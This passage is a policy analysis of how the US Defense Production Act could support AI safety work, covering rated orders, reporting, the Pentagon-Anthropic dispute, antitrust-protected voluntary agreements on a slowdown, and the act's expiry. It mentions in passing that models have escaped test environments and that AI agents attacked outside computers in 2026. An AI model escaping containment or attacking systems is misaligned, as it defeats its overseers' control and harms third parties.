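Under allocation, the act's stronger power, the government could in principle require data centers to set aside some chips for safety work. Before officials control how a good is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced chips might qualify as scarce. But agencies have rarely used this power, and a company ordered to set aside part of its data center for research would very likely go to court.

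### Requiring companies to report

The act also lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI invoked it to require companies to share safety test results with the government, according to AP. Trump repealed the order at the start of his second term.

The government could require every large laboratory to report its computing hours by purpose each month, so that officials could see how much safety work a laboratory was already doing before they paid for more. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the law keeps such information confidential in most cases, so rivals would generally not learn one another's plans. Laboratories could still mislabel their projects, but they would have to do so in a report to the government, before they knew whether a contract was coming.

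The fine for refusing, like the one for ignoring a rated order, is at most $10,000. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on computing in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine is less than 20 seconds of that spending.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Officials came closest to using the act to change an AI model in February 2026, when they wanted fewer safeguards. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until a Friday afternoon to open its technology to unrestricted military use or lose its contract, AP reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to unchecked government use of AI, especially for fully autonomous armed drones and for mass surveillance that could track dissent. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. By then, Anthropic was the only company among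 its peers not supplying technology to a new internal military network.

Officials also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," or to invoke the Defense Production Act and use its products without its approval. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to the military and the second treats its product as essential to national defense.

Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected a lawsuit if neither side backed down, and noted that the government might try to overrule a refusal.

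Much of such a case would depend on what counts as a product. Anthropic could argue that it did not sell a version of its Claude models without safety limits, or that its restrictions on use were among its usual terms of sale. The Pentagon could answer that it wanted the same model Anthropic sold to everyone else and objected only to the conditions.

The day before the deadline, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, threatened only to end the partnership and apply the supply chain label. Anthropic did not relax its rules, and Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products over the next six months, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The administration therefore relied on its power as a customer, which it could use quickly and without having to persuade a judge that a new use of a 1950 law was valid.

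The dispute should worry anyone who wants to use the act for safety. An order to add a safeguard and an order to remove one would rest on the same legal claim, that the government may redesign a company's product because national defense requires it. If a court had accepted that claim from the Pentagon, a later president could have used the ruling to require more safety testing. But a president who won the power to require testing would also give it to a successor who wanted unrestricted weapons.

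In March Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the act to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it 25 to 16, along party lines. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, said Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI and should not force one into this law. The committee's chairman, French Hill, said the act "should be trying to manage scarcity." His view would also rule out most safety orders, because a laboratory's safety research is not a scarce good that the government is waiting to buy.

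### How a voluntary agreement works

Anthropic would slow its research only if the whole industry did the same, which would probably require competitors to agree to hold back their products. Antitrust law exists to prevent such agreements, even when the motive is safety. Companies that made one without legal protection could face lawsuits from the government, customers and rivals.

The act's section on voluntary agreements offers companies a defense against antitrust claims. The president, or an official acting for him, must first find conditions that may directly threaten national defense. Officials can then bring companies together to draft an agreement. Before it takes effect, the official in charge must certify that it is necessary, and the attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve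 its purpose. The government publishes that finding, monitors the meetings, and can approve an agreement for no more than five years at a time.

A company in the agreement can still be sued. To defend itself, it has to show that it acted within the approved terms and followed the rules. The defense fails if the other side proves that the company acted in order to break antitrust law. A laboratory that used safety meetings to agree on prices would therefore have no protection.

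The most recent model is a June 2026 Trump memorandum that let the defense secretary use voluntary agreements to address munitions shortages, which the war with Iran had made urgent. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said the government sometimes needed "the collective wisdom of all the assembled companies," CBS News reported. He wanted defense companies to discuss weak points in their supply chains together, which they might hesitate to do if any exchange of plans could become evidence in an antitrust case.

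Laboratories could follow this approach closely for some safety work. They could tell one another how their models had escaped from test environments, share methods for detecting tampering, or agree on a common set of tests. These activities resemble the munitions talks and would restrict competition only a little.

A joint slowdown would be harder to fit under the act because it would reduce the companies' output, whereas the munitions agreement is meant to increase weapons production. Officials could point to the act's definition of national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure, and to the attacks that AI agents made on outside computers in 2026. The attorney general would still have to explain why shared tests or better security would not be enough. A narrow slowdown would be easiest to defend, such as a promise to hold back one kind of automated research until outside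 evaluators had finished a named set of tests.

The agreement would also bind only those who joined it. It could not stop a foreign laboratory from continuing, and it would offer no defense under another country's competition law.

### The letter, the essay and the accord

People inside the industry asked for a slower pace twice in 2026, in the employees' July letter and in Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally.

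Anthropic could take the first step alone and promised to do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and said his company would match that promise. The second step requires all the main rivals to act together, which would require some answer to the antitrust problem. But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and has no legal force. Each company can do these things by itself, so the accord does not provide for the joint slowdown in Amodei's second step. It also does not give the companies an antitrust defense, which they can get only through the act's procedure.

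That procedure has to start with the president, and Trump said on the day of the signing that he would never "stifle" AI. His view is a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown than the wording of the statute.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Leading AI companies have a commercial reason to favor an industry-wide slowdown, since they could keep earning money from their current models without fear of losing their lead. Critics can reasonably suspect them of acting out of self-interest. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that administrations of both parties use the act to subsidize favored industries. Legal cover for the richest AI companies to slow down together would give such critics another example.

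How much a coordinated slowdown protects the leading company depends on the design of the agreement. Suppose a rival needs 12 months at its normal pace to match the leader's best model. If every company agrees to work at 90% of its usual pace, the rival needs 12 / 0.9, or about 13.3 months, which extends the leader's advantage by more than a month.

Suppose instead that companies agree to stop at a certain level of capability until a shared safety test is ready, and that the test takes six months to develop. The leader has already reached that level and waits, while its rival, still below it, keeps working and is only six months behind when the leader starts again.

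A uniform slowdown thus favors the leaders, while a shared threshold reduces their lead. Officials could use this difference to judge a leading laboratory's motives. If it would sign only a uniform slowdown, critics would have good evidence for their suspicion, but if it accepted a shared threshold, it would be giving up some of its advantage for safety. A shared threshold also carries a risk, because it brings more companies close to the dangerous level at the same time, and the rivals may be less careful than the leader.

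### What already exists for AI

Warp Speed's officials began in May 2020 with a regulator, a funding office, flexible contracts and money that Congress had already approved. An AI program starting in December 2026 would have some of these.

| What a program needs | May 2020 | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agency to judge results | FDA, which could refuse a product | CAISI, which evaluates models but does not license them |
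| Money | About $2 trillion in relief already committed | A stopgap law that bars most new projects |
| Contracting authority | BARDA and the Army's flexible agreements | The Defense Department's flexible agreements, and the act's purchase commitments |
| An agreed test of success | Standard vaccine trials, with a threshold by June 30 | Tests for some specific failures, and none for safety as a whole |
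| Someone in charge | Slaoui and Perna, named at the launch | Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, named in October to head a Super Intelligence Force |

Of the tools Operation Warp Speed used, contracting is the closest match for AI laboratories. The Defense Department can still sign other transaction agreements for prototypes, and a security tool or testing environment would more clearly be a prototype than 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine were.

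The Defense Production Act also lets the government buy goods, or promise to buy them, to expand production needed for national defense. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company with a working tampering detector might win a purchase promise. But these incentives are for expanding production and supply, so they would be much better suited to a tool that is ready to sell than to open-ended research.

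Funding rules could delay a program from the first day. The law that funds the government through December 11 forbids agencies to spend its money on projects that had no funding in fiscal year 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026), so a new AI safety program would need an exception or a separate vote. Exceptions are possible, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that in November the White House sent Congress a list of requests for the next stopgap that included a missile-defense system and NASA's Moon program.

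The new AI office is difficult to assess. Within weeks, Warp Speed's leaders had a dose target and contracts to manage, while the Super Intelligence Force so far has a leader and an accord that nobody can enforce. Clayton's position as intelligence director could help counter the theft of models by foreign governments, but judging whether a model is safe takes different expertise.

### Which steps would take weeks

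The dates from 2020 and 2021 allow a rough estimate of how fast officials could act. The last column assumes that the president wants the program and that Congress has provided money.

| Step | Closest precedent | Likely time for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name leaders and divide duties between departments | 21 days from Warp Speed's launch to the two departments' memorandum | Weeks |
| Place a rated order for computing capacity | The Defense Department already rates all its procurement contracts | Weeks, while the act is in force |
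| Sign contracts for security work or outside access | A median of 54 days for vaccine agreements | Two to three months |
| Approve a voluntary agreement | Under five months for medical supplies in 2020, and nine months before the munitions memorandum | Five months to a year |
| Enlarge the testing office | About a year before the Pentagon's vaccine office got permission to add 75 people | Six months to a year |
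| Agree on a test for one specific failure | 46 days from the launch to the FDA's efficacy threshold | Months |
| Agree on a test of safety as a whole | None | Unknown, and possibly years |

Of the two precedents for voluntary agreements, the one from 2020 moved faster because of the emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency went from an executive order in late March to a published agreement with makers and distributors of medical supplies in mid-August. Cadenazzi had been working on the munitions agreement since about September 2025, but the president's memorandum came only in June 2026, and the terms still had to be drafted. Laboratories that wanted a slowdown before a dangerous step would need to begin the procedure well before they reached it.

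The FDA's 46 days are also a poor guide to how long it takes to create a new test, because the agency was applying methods that researchers had developed over decades. Chen and colleagues drew on existing public tests for their ten failures, so officials could probably write some of those tests into a contract within a few months.

Officials could shorten the wait by starting several steps at once, as Warp Speed did. They could sign small contracts for outside access while the testing office was still hiring, and draft a voluntary agreement before anyone had settled the tests it would refer to. Some of that work would be wasted if the tests turned out differently, but the loss, at a few million dollars for legal drafting and trial contracts, would be tiny compared with what the government spent on factories in 2020.

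Hiring may cause the longest delay, because the people who can test advanced models mostly work for the companies that make them. A House bill to revise the Defense Production Act, H.R. 7688, would let private experts volunteer, train and work temporarily for the government in a national defense emergency. Laboratory employees who joined could be judging their own employers or their employers' rivals, so the government would need conflict-of-interest rules from the start.

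### An expiry date and a new Congress

In early December 2026 the Defense Production Act's temporary powers, including priority ratings, are in force, but only until December 11. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then revived them until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A later extension ran to September 30. The latest extension is a single sentence in H.R. 6500, the stopgap funding law that Trump signed on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

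Another short extension is most likely, since Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950. The White House has suggested a stopgap funding bill until March 31, and Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, wants one that ends in February. It is unclear whether either would also extend the act this time. The annual defense bill could extend it too, but Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some lawmakers fear that bill may fail for the first time in decades.

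If Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse, officials could not place new rated orders for computing capacity, but laboratories could still seek an antitrust defense for working together. Four sections of the act do not expire, including the one on voluntary agreements and the one that protects suppliers who obey rated orders.

H.R. 7688 would make larger changes. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, a month after rejecting Liccardo's amendment. The bill would:

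- renew the temporary powers until September 30, 2031
- allow ratings only in a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that the government has formally declared
- set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, which would consider AI
- raise the fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000

The emergency condition is the most important of these for AI. Officials now need only decide that a program is necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the bill, the president would first have to declare an emergency that covered AI, including before a Pentagon order like the one officials threatened in February. This is a modest barrier, because presidents have declared dozens of national emergencies, but it would force the government to state its reasons in public. A related amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June would limit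 control over civilian distribution of a material to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. That limit would apply if officials allocated chips.

The bill will probably not pass in its present form. The Senate had no companion bill as of August, and any bill not enacted by the end of the year must start again. Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) notes that Democrats will hold larger-than-expected majorities in both chambers from January 3. Since the committee's Democrats backed Liccardo, a ban on blacklisting companies that keep their safeguards would have a much better chance there next year.

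Trump could veto such a ban if it reached him as a separate bill. He would find it harder to reject as part of an extension of the act, because he has used the act in 2026 for munitions, natural gas and motor fuel and would lose some of its powers without an extension. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) already lists AI among the likely disputes in the talks over the defense bill. If the next extension lasts only until February or March, the new majority could attach conditions on AI to the following extension within weeks of taking office.
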